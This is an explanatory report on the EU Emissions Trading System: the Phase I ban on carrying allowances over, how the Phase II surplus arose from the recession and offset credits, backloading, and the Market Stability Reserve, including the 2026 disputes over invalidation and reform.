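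A government that allowed carry-over on its own took an extra risk. Allowances could cross borders freely, so owners in other countries could have sold their spare ones to firms there to exchange for next-phase allowances, unless the government used the limit in the recital. Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues (2004), in *Banning banking in EU emissions trading?*, had predicted the outcome with a simple game-theory model. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, an EU-wide ban was the equilibrium, meaning that no government would gain by allowing carry-over alone. They warned that this could be another prisoner's dilemma and advised governments to decide together.

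France and Poland dropped their plans to allow carry-over during negotiations with the Commission over Phase II, by the time it ruled on their allocation plans on 26 March 2007. The European Commission's *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) had already set conditions that made carry-over unattractive. A government would have to deduct the banked allowances from its Phase II cap, leaving that many fewer to give to other plants. The Commission also considered carry-over a form of state aid, the support for particular firms that EU law restricts, because the government would be giving away something it could have sold as a Kyoto emission unit. It thought such aid would probably be unlawful unless the firm could prove that its spare allowances came from real emission cuts.

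That test was hard to pass. Even for whole countries, Ellerman and Buchner could give only a wide range for how much of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions.

### Two prices for the same tonne

In 2006 and 2007, Phase I allowances traded alongside contracts for Phase II allowances to be delivered from 2008. Both prices fell when the first verified emissions figures came out. The Phase I price then kept falling towards zero, while the Phase II price rose to as much as €20. Alberola and Chevallier attribute that rise mainly to the Commission's insistence on tighter caps.

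In December 2007, Phase I allowances cost five cents each, so a coal-fired power station that emitted a million tonnes that month could cover its emissions for €50,000. Covering the same emissions a month later required Phase II allowances and cost over €20 million. The station's owner therefore had almost no financial reason to burn less coal in December but a strong one in January, even though the emissions did the same damage to the climate in both months.

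Traders would normally have closed such a price gap by buying the cheap allowances and delivering them against the expensive contracts, but the ban on carry-over made that impossible. The ban led to a price near zero only because there was also a surplus. If plants had been short of allowances, the same ban could have pushed the price towards €60.

### What the price data show

Alberola and Chevallier tested these ideas on daily Phase I prices from Powernext, a French exchange, between July 2005 and May 2007. They split the period at the April 2006 price crash and estimated how daily price changes depended on interest rates, stock market returns, the Ellerman-Parsons probability and official communications between France, Poland and the Commission about their Phase II plans. They then added oil and gas prices and temperatures to see whether the results held.

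If prices had followed Hotelling's rule, the coefficient on the interest-rate term would have been 1. The estimates were close to zero or negative, and the tests rejected the rule for the whole period and for both parts of it. Alberola and Chevallier conclude that Phase I prices did not properly reflect what it cost plants to cut emissions.

The probability of shortage had a significant effect on the price only after the crash, when traders knew roughly how many allowances plants needed. The variable for France's decision to give up carry-over was also significant after the crash and over the whole period, while the Polish variable was not. Adding the energy variables did not change this. Alberola and Chevallier infer that the French decision helped push the price down.

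The evidence for this last step is weaker than the argument behind it. The French coefficient is positive, which would ordinarily mean that the price did better around those dates, not worse. The probability of shortage is calculated from the price of a Phase I contract, so it must move with Phase I prices to some extent. The models explain at most about 28% of the variation in daily price changes. The published version, Alberola and Chevallier's *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (2009), also finds evidence that the Polish decision had an effect, so the results depend partly on how the model is set up. The gap between the two contracts is better evidence that the ban mattered, because both gave the right to emit one tonne, yet by the end only the one usable after 2007 had any real value.

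Experiments before the crash had similar results. In a simulation in Germany with companies and a control group of students, Schleich and colleagues found that combining a ban on carrying over allowances with lenient targets reduced efficiency further, on top of the lost flexibility in when to cut emissions. According to Alberola and Chevallier, players in a related game by Ehrhart, Hoppe and colleagues (*The role of auctions and forward markets in the EU ETS*, 2005) invested too little in emission cuts while the price was low, then too much when a tighter cap in the next phase made the price spike. In the real market, the price did jump at the start of Phase II, but the recession soon brought it down again.

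### Carry-over since Phase II

From Phase II onward, plants have been able to carry over as many unused allowances as they like. Governments had to replace each unused Phase II allowance with a Phase III one. Phase III allowances were at first valid for eight years, after which governments had to replace unused ones too, but a later version of *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* made all allowances issued since 2013 valid indefinitely. Allowances issued since 2021 are marked with their ten-year period and cannot cover emissions from before it, so plants still cannot borrow from a later phase.

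Whether allowances could be carried into the next phase had a large effect on prices. In Phase I, a first-year surplus of about 4% was enough to start a fall in the price to almost zero. A much bigger surplus built up in Phase II, but the price never fell below about €6 because owners could use their allowances in Phase III. Grubb and Neuhoff had pointed out in 2006 that, because allowances could be banked past 2012, Phase II prices would depend directly on expectations of later policy.

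But a surplus now carries over into the next phase. Plants can emit as much as the new cap allows plus whatever they have banked, so a tighter cap does not guarantee lower emissions in the years it covers. The EU later set up the Market Stability Reserve to deal with the surplus, and had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*.

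The same problem has come up in the Phase V debate. In *Getting the balance right*, Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, expects about 800 million unused allowances to pass from Phase IV into Phase V, with about another billion in the reserve. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (July 2026) found that supply under the Commission's proposal would be well above projected demand because of this carry-over, a slower fall in the cap, and extra allowances for investment and carbon removal.

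Öko-Institut's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026), an analysis for the environmental group WWF Germany, estimates that allowances over 2031–2040 could exceed the emissions compatible with the EU's 2040 climate target by up to 620 million, or about 10%. If plants used those extra allowances, other parts of the economy would have to cut more to meet the target. Governments had the same worry when they refused to carry Phase I allowances into the Kyoto period.

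### Firewall or carry-over

If a government sets a cap too high, a ban on carry-over keeps the mistake from affecting the next phase. Grubb and Neuhoff warned in 2006 that banking the Phase I surplus without correcting its cause could repeat the problem in Phase II. If all three years of Phase I had ended with a surplus like that of 2005, plants would have carried over about 240 million allowances with banking allowed. The Phase II cap was 6.5% below 2005 emissions, or about 720 million tonnes over five years, so the banked allowances could have undone a third of that reduction.

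The firewall also wiped out the value of unused allowances that firms had freed by cutting emissions. A cement plant that spent €15 a tonne in 2005 to free 50,000 allowances, and kept them for safety until the end of 2007, lost €750,000. A firm that expects this again will cut no more than it needs to in the current phase, even when cutting early is cheaper. Banking rewards early cuts and steadies prices, since a warm winter or a poor year for industry no longer makes allowances worthless. Alberola and Chevallier note that banking was a major part of the American sulphur dioxide programme's success.

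When a phase has more allowances than plants use, letting them bank the surplus for the next phase can raise total emissions, because those allowances would otherwise expire unused. Supporters of banking can argue that it changes only when plants emit, since each tonne still needs an allowance, but that is true only if plants would otherwise have used every allowance.

For Phase I the ban was probably the better choice. The phase lasted only three years, its caps rested on unverified data, and the Kyoto targets were about to take effect. Repeating the ban at the end of every phase would have been much harder to defend, because each time the price would have fallen toward zero or risen toward the penalty. Such a price gives little guidance to a firm planning a furnace that will run for 30 years.

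There were ways to combine the two rules. The Commission's condition that governments deduct banked allowances from the next cap would have protected both the allowances' owners and the climate target, at the expense of plants that had none to spare. Another option was to exchange old allowances at a discount. At two old allowances for one new one, the 240 million would have become 120 million, and with Phase II allowances at €20, each old one would have been worth about €10. But a discount takes the same share from a plant that invested in cleaner equipment as from one that received too many allowances.

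## How recession and offset credits built the surplus after 2008

When the Commission ruled on the last Phase II plan in October 2007, it expected the new caps to be demanding. They were demanding only in 2008, when plants emitted 106 million tonnes more than the allowances governments had issued for that year covered. Then the recession cut plants' output while they surrendered more and more offset credits from projects abroad. By the end of 2012 they had a surplus of about 1.75 billion allowances, enough for 11 months of emissions.

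### The Phase II account

The yearly figures below are in millions and cover the EU member states. They come from the European Commission's *Information provided on the functioning of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2012).

| Year | Allowances issued | Offset credits used | Verified emissions | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,994 | 82 | 2,100 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,024 | 81 | 1,860 | +244 |
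| 2010 | 2,070 | 134 | 1,919 | +285 |
| 2011 | 2,084 | 252 | 1,886 | +450 |
| Total | 8,171 | 549 | 7,765 | +955 |

Credits count as supply because a plant that surrenders one keeps an allowance it would otherwise have used. In 2008, allowances for that year and credits together fell 24 million tonnes short of emissions, and plants covered the difference with allowances they had just received for 2009.

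Over all five years, governments issued an average of 2,083.3 million allowances a year, or 10,417 million in total, according to the European Environment Agency's *Trends and projections in Europe 2013* (2013). Plants surrendered 8,661 million allowances and 1,047 million credits, according to Mondo Visione's *2012 Saw Continuing Decline In Emissions But Growing Surplus Of Allowances* (2013). That left about 1,756 million allowances unused. The official count is almost the same, at 1,749,540,826 (European Commission, 2020). The Commission still includes it in the surplus calculation it publishes each year (European Commission, 2026).

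A larger figure of almost two billion also appears in official documents, such as the European Commission's *continuing decline in emissions but growing surplus of allowances in 2012* (2013). This figure includes Phase III allowances that the EU sold early, partly to pay for clean-energy demonstration projects.

If plants had emitted the same amount without using credits, they would have needed another 1,047 million allowances, leaving a surplus of about 700 million. By this measure, credits account for 60% of the Phase II surplus. Their true effect was probably somewhat smaller, because without them the allowance price would have been higher and plants would have cut their emissions more. Carbon Market Watch's *International offsets undermine European climate goals* (2012) attributed at least three quarters of the surplus to credits, but that matches the Commission's forecast for 2020 rather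 than the share in 2012.

### A fixed cap in a recession

Suppose a cement works receives 950,000 free allowances a year and emits a million tonnes, so it has to buy 50,000 more. If builders then order 20% less cement, the works emits 800,000 tonnes and has 150,000 allowances to sell, without any change to its kilns. As the same thing happens at other works, more of them have allowances to sell and fewer need to buy. The Phase II rules had no mechanism for reducing the number of allowances in response.

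Cement and lime plants emitted almost 20% less in 2009 than in 2005, and 25% less by 2012. Each year from 2008 to 2012, they received an average of 215 million free allowances and emitted an average of 158 million tonnes. The European Environment Agency found that emissions from cement, steel and refining closely followed production, and concluded that lower output explained the fall better than improved efficiency did.

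The system covers industries that suffer more than most in a recession. The EU economy shrank by 4.3% in 2009, but emissions from the covered plants fell by 11.4%. Emissions from the rest of the economy fell by only about 4%, according to the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012). An error of a few percentage points in forecasting economic growth can therefore cause a much larger error in forecasting demand for allowances.

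The allowance price halved in the winter of 2008–09 but then held at around €15 for two years, because owners could bank their allowances for a time when the cap would be lower. Power companies also had a new reason to buy, since most of them would stop receiving free allowances in 2013. They sell part of their electricity up to three years ahead and like to secure the allowances for it at the time of the sale, so in 2011 they began buying for 2013. In an example from the European Commission, a company that emits 100 tonnes a year and gets 99 free allowances buys one allowance in 2010, 26 in 2011 and 51 in 2012.

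Traders feared that this demand would make the price jump, so in 2011 the EU decided to auction 120 million Phase III allowances a year early. The Commission was then forecasting growth of 1.9% for 2012. By February 2012 it had cut that forecast to zero, and the price had already dropped below €10.

### Offset credits and the rush to use them

The Kyoto Protocol created two kinds of offset credit. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned a credit for each tonne of emissions it prevented. Joint Implementation (JI) did the same for projects in countries that had Kyoto targets. In both schemes, the number of credits depended on a baseline, an estimate of emissions without the project. If a wind farm replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes a year, it earns 100,000 credits a year. But if the developer would have built it anyway, the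 credits represent no extra cut, and a European plant that uses them emits 100,000 tonnes more than the cap allows.

JI had a partial safeguard, because the host country had to give up one of its own Kyoto emission units for every credit issued. This safeguard was weak in countries that had far more units than they needed.

The EU allowed offset credits mainly to keep compliance costs down. Plants could use about 1.4 billion of them in Phase II, and they used 75% of that. China supplied 63% of the CDM credits and India 16%. Plants could use the rest of their limit up to 2020, so they had to decide when to use credits as well as how many.

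A plant could profit from a credit even if it had plenty of allowances. If an allowance costs €7 and a credit €3, the plant gains €4 by surrendering a credit in place of an allowance and selling the allowance. It can also bank the allowance for later. So the recession, which reduced the need for credits, did not reduce their use.

The most disputed credits came from factories that destroyed industrial gases. One of these, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a refrigerant. It traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned more than 10,000 credits. At €10 each, those credits would be worth over €100,000, far more than it costs to destroy the gas. Critics feared that factories would make extra gas to earn credits for destroying it. By early 2012, HFC-23 projects had produced 45% of all CDM credits, and projects that destroyed nitrous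 oxide had produced another 22%. The European Commission concluded that some industrial-gas credits delivered too little emission reduction for the money.

In early 2011 the EU banned credits from HFC-23 projects and from nitrous oxide projects at adipic acid plants, starting in Phase III. Plants could still surrender them for their 2012 emissions until the end of April 2013. From 2013, credits from new CDM projects would also count only if the projects were in the least developed countries. Owners who might soon be unable to sell their credits therefore had reason to offer them cheaply. Plants surrendered over 500 million credits for 2012, 26% of everything they surrendered for that year. They used 378 million JI credits in the whole phase, 285 million of them for 2012. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) acknowledges that credit use could in principle have fallen along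 with demand, but that the coming ban pushed it up. The EU's two years' notice therefore increased the surplus in the short run.

How much these credits did for the climate remains disputed. Carbon Market Watch expected them to raise global emissions by 1.6 billion tonnes by 2020. That is about as many credits as plants could use over the period from 2008, so the figure holds only if hardly any credits represented a real cut. Stephan and Bellassen's *EU ETS and Kyoto credits* estimates that the two schemes together avoided more than two billion tonnes and that the CDM attracted over €300 billion of private investment. The estimate of avoided emissions depends on the projects' baselines being right. The large share of industrial-gas credits is a good reason to doubt it, though destroying HFC-23 that a factory would otherwise have released was a real and very cheap cut.

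### What pushed the price down

Koch, Fuss and colleagues, in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, tried to separate the causes with monthly data from January 2008 to October 2013, when the price fell from almost €30 to about €5. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how far one quantity moves with several others:

Monthly change in allowance price = effects of fuel prices, economic outlook, wind and solar output, hydropower and credits issued + unexplained remainder

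Their best measure of the outlook was the Economic Sentiment Indicator, an EU index built from business surveys. When it fell by 1%, the allowance price fell by about 1.2%. When wind and solar output rose by 1%, the price fell by only 0.11% to 0.14%, much less than earlier simulations had predicted. Offset credits had a statistically significant but tiny effect.

Together, these factors explained about 10% of the variation in monthly price changes. The economic outlook accounted for around 40% of that 10%, and wind and solar power for 23%. Koch and colleagues then added markers for eight political events, including the ban on industrial-gas credits and two votes in the European Parliament, and the explained share rose to 44%. Oddly, the price fell when the Commission proposed to hold back allowances and when it published options for tightening the system. Koch and colleagues suggest that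 traders did not believe the reforms would happen, but call this only a first indication. Each marker covers a whole month, so it also includes the effect of everything else that moved the price that month.

The study's low explained share means that its model predicts monthly price movements poorly, and it leaves open how much of the long decline each cause produced. The study therefore does not show that recession and renewable energy caused at most 10% of the decline, although the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Carbon price drop* reported that it did. If a steady cause took 33 cents off the price every month while daily news moved it up or down by €2, the steady cause would account for the whole €23 fall after 70 months but explain none of the variation from one month to the next.

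Another weakness of the finding on credits is that Koch and colleagues had monthly figures only for CDM credits issued worldwide, not for those European plants surrendered, and had to leave out JI credits altogether. Traders also knew the limit on credits in advance, so the price may have reflected much of the credits' effect before plants used them.

Other researchers split the fall in emissions, rather than the fall in price, among its causes. The French climate economics institute I4CE (2013) estimated that plants emitted 1.2 billion tonnes less over 2005–2011 than they would have under business as usual. CDC Climat's *Tendances Carbone* attributes 40% to 50% of the reduction to renewable energy, 20% to 30% to the economic crisis, 10% to 20% to lower energy use per unit of output, and 10% to 20% to power companies switching from coal to gas. Öko-Institut (2012), however, found that support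 for renewables had contributed little to the surplus, which it attributed to offset credits and the crisis.

These findings are compatible. A surplus grows when emissions fall further than the people who set the cap expected. Öko-Institut argued that renewables had grown roughly as planned, but it was comparing their growth with assumptions made in 2008, when the EU was preparing the Phase III cap. The Phase II caps predated those assumptions, so renewables may have added more to the surplus before 2013 than after.

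The direction of each effect is clear enough, but nobody has reliably worked out how much of the €23 each factor accounts for. The European Commission said it could not determine this.

### A sound baseline and a fall in demand

Critics saw the new surplus as another case of over-allocation. *Losing the lead?*, Morris's report for the campaign group Sandbag, put industrial over-allocation in the original caps at 900 million tonnes. In Climate Home News' *EU carbon credit surplus doubles in 2012*, he said that policymakers had set the carbon budgets too high and so let firms pollute as usual for years.

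The first year of each phase is the best test of its baseline, because other conditions have had the least time to change. In 2005, plants received 3.9% more allowances than they needed. In 2008, governments issued 5% fewer than plants needed, even though the economy was weakening by the autumn. The Phase II caps, which the Commission had based on verified emissions, were therefore tight relative to demand when they took effect.

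Morris was right that industry had too many allowances. According to the European Environment Agency, plants outside the combustion category received about 178 million more free allowances a year than they used, or 890 million over the phase. The recession caused part of this excess. Combustion plants received 122 million fewer free allowances a year than they needed. Governments had shared out the allowances unevenly, but this does not mean the total was too large.

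The limit on credits is harder to defend. The cap was 6% below 2005 emissions, but with the credits allowed on top of it, plants could have emitted about 2,363 million tonnes a year, 6.5% more than in 2005. Neuhoff and colleagues had warned in 2006 of a surplus if plants used 200 million credits a year. They tested looser caps than the Commission eventually approved, but plants did use about 209 million credits a year.

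By a rough calculation, if plants had kept emitting 2,100 million tonnes a year, as in 2008, they would have been about 160 million allowances short over the five years. The credits they used would have turned that shortage into a surplus of nearly 900 million. Lower emissions added a similar amount. So there would probably have been a large surplus even without the recession, and a smaller one without the credits.

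The two causes call for different remedies. The EU could have foreseen the credit limit's effect from the data it had in 2007, and a lower limit would have prevented much of the surplus. Better emissions data would not have revealed the coming recession. To deal with the recession, the EU needed a way to change supply after setting the cap, and it began to build one with backloading and the Market Stability Reserve.

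### Credits in the 2026 proposal

EU law created no new rights to use international credits after 2020. The Commission's proposal of 17 July 2026 would bring credits back, but with restrictions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Plants could not surrender credits themselves. The cap would fall more slowly from 2036, creating up to 260 million extra allowances by 2040. Governments would auction these, and an EU facility would spend the revenue on credits under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission cuts. If the Commission reported in January 2033 that too few good credits were available, the cap would fall faster instead. Parliament and governments still have to negotiate the proposal.

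Public purchase removes the incentive that caused the rush in 2012, since no plant could gain by swapping a cheap credit for an allowance. The total number of credits is also only a quarter of what plants used in Phase II. But the cap will be much smaller by 2040. Graichen and colleagues put it at 302 million allowances for the EU, of which about 87 million would depend on credits. Credits would therefore account for more than a quarter of the cap, whereas they made up 10.8% of what plants surrendered in Phase II.

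Graichen and colleagues object that the system would get 37% of all the credits the EU may use towards its 2040 target, though the cap would equal only 29% of the EU's gross emissions that year. They would keep some credits in reserve in case forests and soils absorb less carbon than planned. They also warn that cuts elsewhere might not match the extra emissions inside the system. For example, selling 260 million allowances at €80 each would raise €20.8 billion, which would buy only 208 million credits at €100 each.

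Laurent, Spignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the bar*, a paper for the environmental group Bellona Europa, support buying credits through a public facility but oppose building them into the cap in advance. EU climate law permits credits up to a maximum, and they fear the proposal would turn that maximum into a target. It would also spend money abroad that could help European factories cut their emissions. They would keep the stricter cap until the EU had established that it needed credits and that good ones were available, and then loosen it only in proportion to the number used.

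## Backloading and the Market Stability Reserve

The EU first responded to the surplus by delaying the sale of allowances. In 2012 the Commission proposed to withhold 900 million allowances from the auctions of the next few years and sell them at the end of Phase III, which became known as backloading. It left the cap and free allocation unchanged.

Under the final schedule, governments auctioned 400 million fewer allowances in 2014, 300 million fewer in 2015 and 200 million fewer in 2016, according to Vivid Economics' *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2021), a study for the Commission. They were to sell 300 million of the withheld allowances in 2019 and the other 600 million in 2020.

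Poland and much of heavy industry opposed the plan, arguing that the EU was interfering in a market because it disliked the price, and that more expensive allowances would hurt firms during a slump. Supporters answered that the price was too low to influence any investment. On 16 April 2013 the European Parliament rejected the plan by 334 votes to 315, with 63 abstentions, and the price fell to about €3. Parliament approved an amended version on 3 July by 344 votes to 311, with 46 abstentions. This version let the Commission change the auction timetable only once, for at most 900 million allowances. Governments agreed in December, and the smaller auctions began in March 2014.

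Backloading alone did not change the total supply of allowances for 2013–2020. While auctions were small, plants and traders could use 900 million of their 1.75 billion banked allowances, then replace them in 2019 and 2020. If they expected every withheld allowance to return on schedule, they had little reason to pay much more in 2014. Backloading could raise the price for long only if they came to believe some of the withheld allowances would never return.

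In October 2015 the EU created the Market Stability Reserve and decided to put the 900 million backloaded allowances there instead of auctioning them. The Commission had wanted the reserve to start in 2021, but Parliament and national governments brought the date forward to January 2019.

### How the Commission counts the surplus

The reserve follows a fixed rule, so nobody has to vote on each intervention. Everything depends on one number, the allowances in circulation at the end of the previous year:

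Allowances in circulation = allowances issued and offset credits used since 2008 − verified emissions since 2008 − allowances cancelled voluntarily

Allowances in the reserve do not count as issued. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the latest calculation, which starts from the surplus carried over from Phase II and adds everything since. The figures are in millions.

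| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carried over from Phase II | 1,750 |
| Free allocation, 2013–2025 | 9,230 |
| Auctions, 2013–2025 | 8,779 |
| Sales to fund clean-energy demonstration projects | 300 |
| Offset credits used for 2013–2020 emissions | 497 |
| Allowances governments cancelled to help meet other climate targets | 37 |
| **Total supply** | **20,593** |
| Verified emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,569 |
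| Voluntary cancellations | −1 |
| **In circulation at the end of 2025** | **1,023** |

The official count is somewhat higher than the number of allowances firms can use. For example, some governments may cancel allowances from their own auctions to help meet their targets for sectors outside the system, such as road transport and farming. Nobody can use the 37 million allowances they have cancelled this way, but the law treats them as still in circulation.

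Aviation caused a larger gap. Airlines received too few allowances of their own and bought more from the general market, but for years the count excluded both their allowances and their emissions. Vivid Economics calculated that this had inflated the count by 150 million by 2019. The count has included aviation and shipping since 2024, but it still leaves out what airlines bought before then.

### When the reserve takes in and releases allowances

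The rule for each year depends on where the count falls:

- Above 1,096 million, governments withhold 24% of the count from auctions.
- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, they withhold only the excess over 833 million.
- Between 400 million and 833 million, the reserve does nothing.
- Below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million allowances for auction.

With 1,500 million allowances in circulation, governments withhold 24% of them, or 360 million. With 1,000 million, they withhold the 167 million above 833 million. With 350 million, they auction an extra 100 million from the reserve. In all three cases only the auctions change, not free allocation. Each country gives up allowances in proportion to its share of the auctions, but the extra auction allowances that poorer member states receive are exempt until the end of 2030.

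The 833 million figure comes from the reserve's original design, which set the intake at 12% and allowed no intake smaller than 100 million. Twelve percent of 833 million is 100 million. A 2018 reform doubled the rate to 24% for the first five years, and a 2023 reform extended the higher rate.

The 2023 reform also added the band between 833 and 1,096 million to remove a sudden jump in the intake. Vivid Economics pointed out that under the earlier rule, a count of 830 million would have led to no intake, while 835 million would have led to an intake of over 200 million, more than a fifth of the auctions it expected in 2023. A small correction to the emissions data could have decided which happened. The intake now rises smoothly from zero. The band ends at 1,096 million because the two formulas give the same answer there, with 24% of the count and the excess over 833 million both equal to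 263 million. The jump at 400 million remains, since a count of 401 million brings no release and 399 million brings the full 100 million.

The reserve responds slowly. If a recession cuts emissions in 2027, the effect appears in the count that the Commission publishes in spring 2028. Governments then withhold allowances in equal monthly amounts from September 2028 to August 2029, so the first adjustment ends 20 months after the end of 2027. At 24% a year, the reserve takes about three years to absorb half of the new surplus, with 76% left after one round, 58% after two and 44% after three. But traders can work out the coming intakes as soon as they see emissions falling, so the price may respond long before the auctions shrink.

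### Counts and intakes since 2019

The table shows the official counts and the intakes that followed, in millions of allowances.

| Count at the end of | Allowances in circulation | Withheld from auctions | Period of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,655 | 265 | January–August 2019 |
| 2018 | 1,655 | 397 | September 2019–August 2020 |
| 2019 | 1,385 | 308 | September 2020–August 2021 |
| 2020 | 1,579 | 379 | September 2021–August 2022 |
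| 2021 | 1,449 | 348 | September 2022–August 2023 |
| 2022 | 1,135 | 272 | September 2023–August 2024 |
| 2023 | 1,112 | 267 | September 2024–August 2025 |
| 2024 | 1,148 | 276 | September 2025–August 2026 |
| 2025 | 1,023 | 190 | September 2026–August 2027 |

The reserve's first intake was only 16% of the allowances in circulation because it covered eight months. The third intake would have been 333 million allowances, but the Commission reduced it after Britain left the system. By the end of August 2026, governments had withheld about 2.5 billion allowances under the reserve's rule, in addition to the 900 million from backloading.

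The count rose by almost 200 million in 2020, when the pandemic cut emissions, and by 3% in 2024. The 2024 increase came mainly from extra allowances the EU sold to pay for REPowerEU, its plan to end dependence on Russian fossil fuels, as Commerzbank's Barbara Lambrecht explains in FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025). The reserve takes in more allowances when the count is higher, so it later took back part of what the EU had added.

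The latest count of allowances in circulation is the first to fall below 1,096 million, so the formula that withholds fewer allowances applies for the first time. Governments will withhold 85 million fewer than the year before, as Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported.

The gentler formula may still withhold more than it appears to. The new intake of 190 million allowances equals the excess over 833 million at the end of 2025. But at that date, about 184 million allowances, two thirds of the previous intake, had yet to be withheld from the 2026 auctions, and the count does not deduct them. Governments will therefore withhold 374 million allowances between January 2026 and August 2027 in response to a surplus that was 190 million above the threshold. If emissions otherwise matched supply, this would reduce the number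 in circulation to about 650 million, still well above the 400 million at which releases begin.

### Invalidation

As first designed, the reserve delayed allowances as backloading had, but for longer. Every allowance in it would eventually return to the market, at a rate of 100 million a year. By the end of 2022 the reserve held about 3 billion allowances, which would take about 30 years to release at that rate.

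The 2018 reform turned much of the delay into a permanent cut. From 2023, any allowances in the reserve above the number auctioned in the previous year would become invalid. In 2021, analysts expected the rule to remove 1.7 to 2.4 billion allowances in 2023, and on 1 January 2023 it removed about 2.5 billion.

Because the limit was tied to auction volumes, a larger intake both added to the reserve and lowered the amount it could hold the following year, a side effect Vivid Economics had described before the rule took effect. For example, if governments planned to auction 700 million allowances and the reserve took 200 million of them, only 500 million would be sold, so the reserve could keep only 500 million the following year. Giving plants fewer free allowances and auctioning more would have raised the limit and saved allowances from invalidation. The 2023 reform replaced this limit with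 a fixed one of 400 million from 2024.

About 382 million allowances expired on 1 January 2024 and another 271 million a year later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2024, including the first round, at 3.2 billion. That is about three years of current emissions.

By that point, the reserve had received 900 million allowances from backloading and 2.7 billion from other sources, and it held 400 million after invalidation. The intakes in the table account for about 2.1 billion of the 2.7 billion. Most of the rest were Phase III allowances that governments had set aside for plants but never handed out, for example because a plant had closed.

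The European Commission concludes that the reserve has eliminated the historical surplus, which it measures as the 917 million allowances in circulation above 833 million at the end of 2012. Permanent backloading alone would have removed almost all of that surplus. The reserve took in nearly four times as many allowances, yet the number in circulation was still above 833 million at the end of 2025. Most of what the reserve absorbed was therefore surplus that would have built up after 2012.

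With the limit fixed at 400 million allowances and no releases, the reserve has in effect become a way of cancelling allowances. It held 400 million after the invalidation of January 2025, took in 270 million during the year, and held 400 million again on 1 January 2026. Another 270 million must therefore have been invalidated, which brings the total to about 3.4 billion.

### The 2026 dispute over invalidation

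On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to end invalidation. It argued that the rule had achieved its purpose and that from the mid-2030s, when the cap would be very low, the market would face a shortage of allowances rather than a surplus. A reserve of 400 million allowances could then release 100 million a year for only four years. The Commission also expected continued invalidation to raise prices immediately and later, because it reduces the total number of allowances that plants can ever use. It presented the proposal as a short-term response to high and volatile energy prices, an issue EU leaders had raised in March.

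Ending invalidation would not have put any extra allowances on sale in 2026. Allowances would have stayed in the reserve until the number in circulation fell below 400 million, less than half its current level. Any effect on the price in the meantime would have come from traders expecting a larger supply in the 2030s.

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch urged legislators to reject the plan. It warned of a new period of oversupply and low prices, according to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026). The Commission did no separate impact assessment for the proposal and relied on the analysis it was preparing for the wider review in July.

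On 20 October, Parliament and governments agreed on a compromise to keep invalidation but raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). They also agreed that the wider review should consider gradually lowering the limit again.

Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, a page on the vote-tracking site Votemap, shows that the four centrist and green groups cast 366 of the votes in favour and none against. Most of the opposition came from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, while 63 members of the conservative ECR group abstained. The Council, which represents the governments, had promised in a letter of 28 October to accept the text if Parliament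 passed it, but still had to adopt it formally. The decision takes effect on the third day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the limit of 400 million applies until then.

The timing matters because invalidation has so far taken place on 1 January each year. The reserve began 2026 with 400 million allowances and is due to take in about 247 million during the year, bringing it to about 647 million. Those 247 million would be invalidated at the start of 2027 under the old limit but would all remain valid under the new one.

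The extra room will soon fill, though. The reserve is already scheduled to take in 127 million allowances from January to August 2027, which would bring it to about 774 million. Unless the limit changes again, the excess over 700 million would expire at the start of 2028. The deal enlarges the reserve by at most 300 million allowances, or three more years of releases at the current rate, whereas the Commission's proposal would have let it grow without limit.

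### The July proposal for smaller interventions

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed further changes to the reserve as part of its plan for Phase V. ICAP, a forum of governments that run or plan carbon markets, describes them in *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). From 2028 the intake rate would return to 12%. The upper end of the band would fall from 1,096 million to 947 million, the point at which 12% of the count equals the excess over 833 million. A new band between 300 and 400 million would make releases gradual as well.

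The table compares the current rules with those proposed for 2028, in millions of allowances.

| Allowances in circulation | Current rules | Proposed rules for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 360 withheld | 180 withheld |
| 1,000 | 167 withheld | 120 withheld |
| 900 | 67 withheld | 67 withheld |
| 600 | No change | No change |
| 350 | 100 released | 50 released |
| 250 | 100 released | 100 released |

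The lower rate matters only when the surplus is large. At 12% a year, the reserve would take more than five years to absorb half of a large new surplus, compared with about three at 24%. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) presents the slower pace as an advantage for industry because allowances would stay in the market longer.

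The proposal would also correct the count of allowances in circulation for those that airlines bought from the general market between 2012 and 2023. This would lower the count by about 173 million from 2028, so intakes would be smaller and releases would start sooner. Applied to the latest count, the correction would leave about 850 million allowances and reduce the intake from 190 million to 17 million.

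From 2029, all the thresholds and the maximum release would fall by 4% a year, because a smaller market needs fewer spare allowances. In 2040, after 12 cuts, the threshold for intakes would be about 510 million allowances and the threshold for releases about 245 million.

Graichen and colleagues welcome the moving thresholds but point out that the cap would shrink much faster than the thresholds. In 2019 the cap was more than twice the intake threshold. By 2030 it would be only about 10% above that threshold, and by 2040 about 40% below it. The market could then hold a surplus of more than a year's worth of new allowances without triggering any intake. Whether that is too much depends on how many allowances firms will want to hold by then, for example to cover electricity they have sold in advance.

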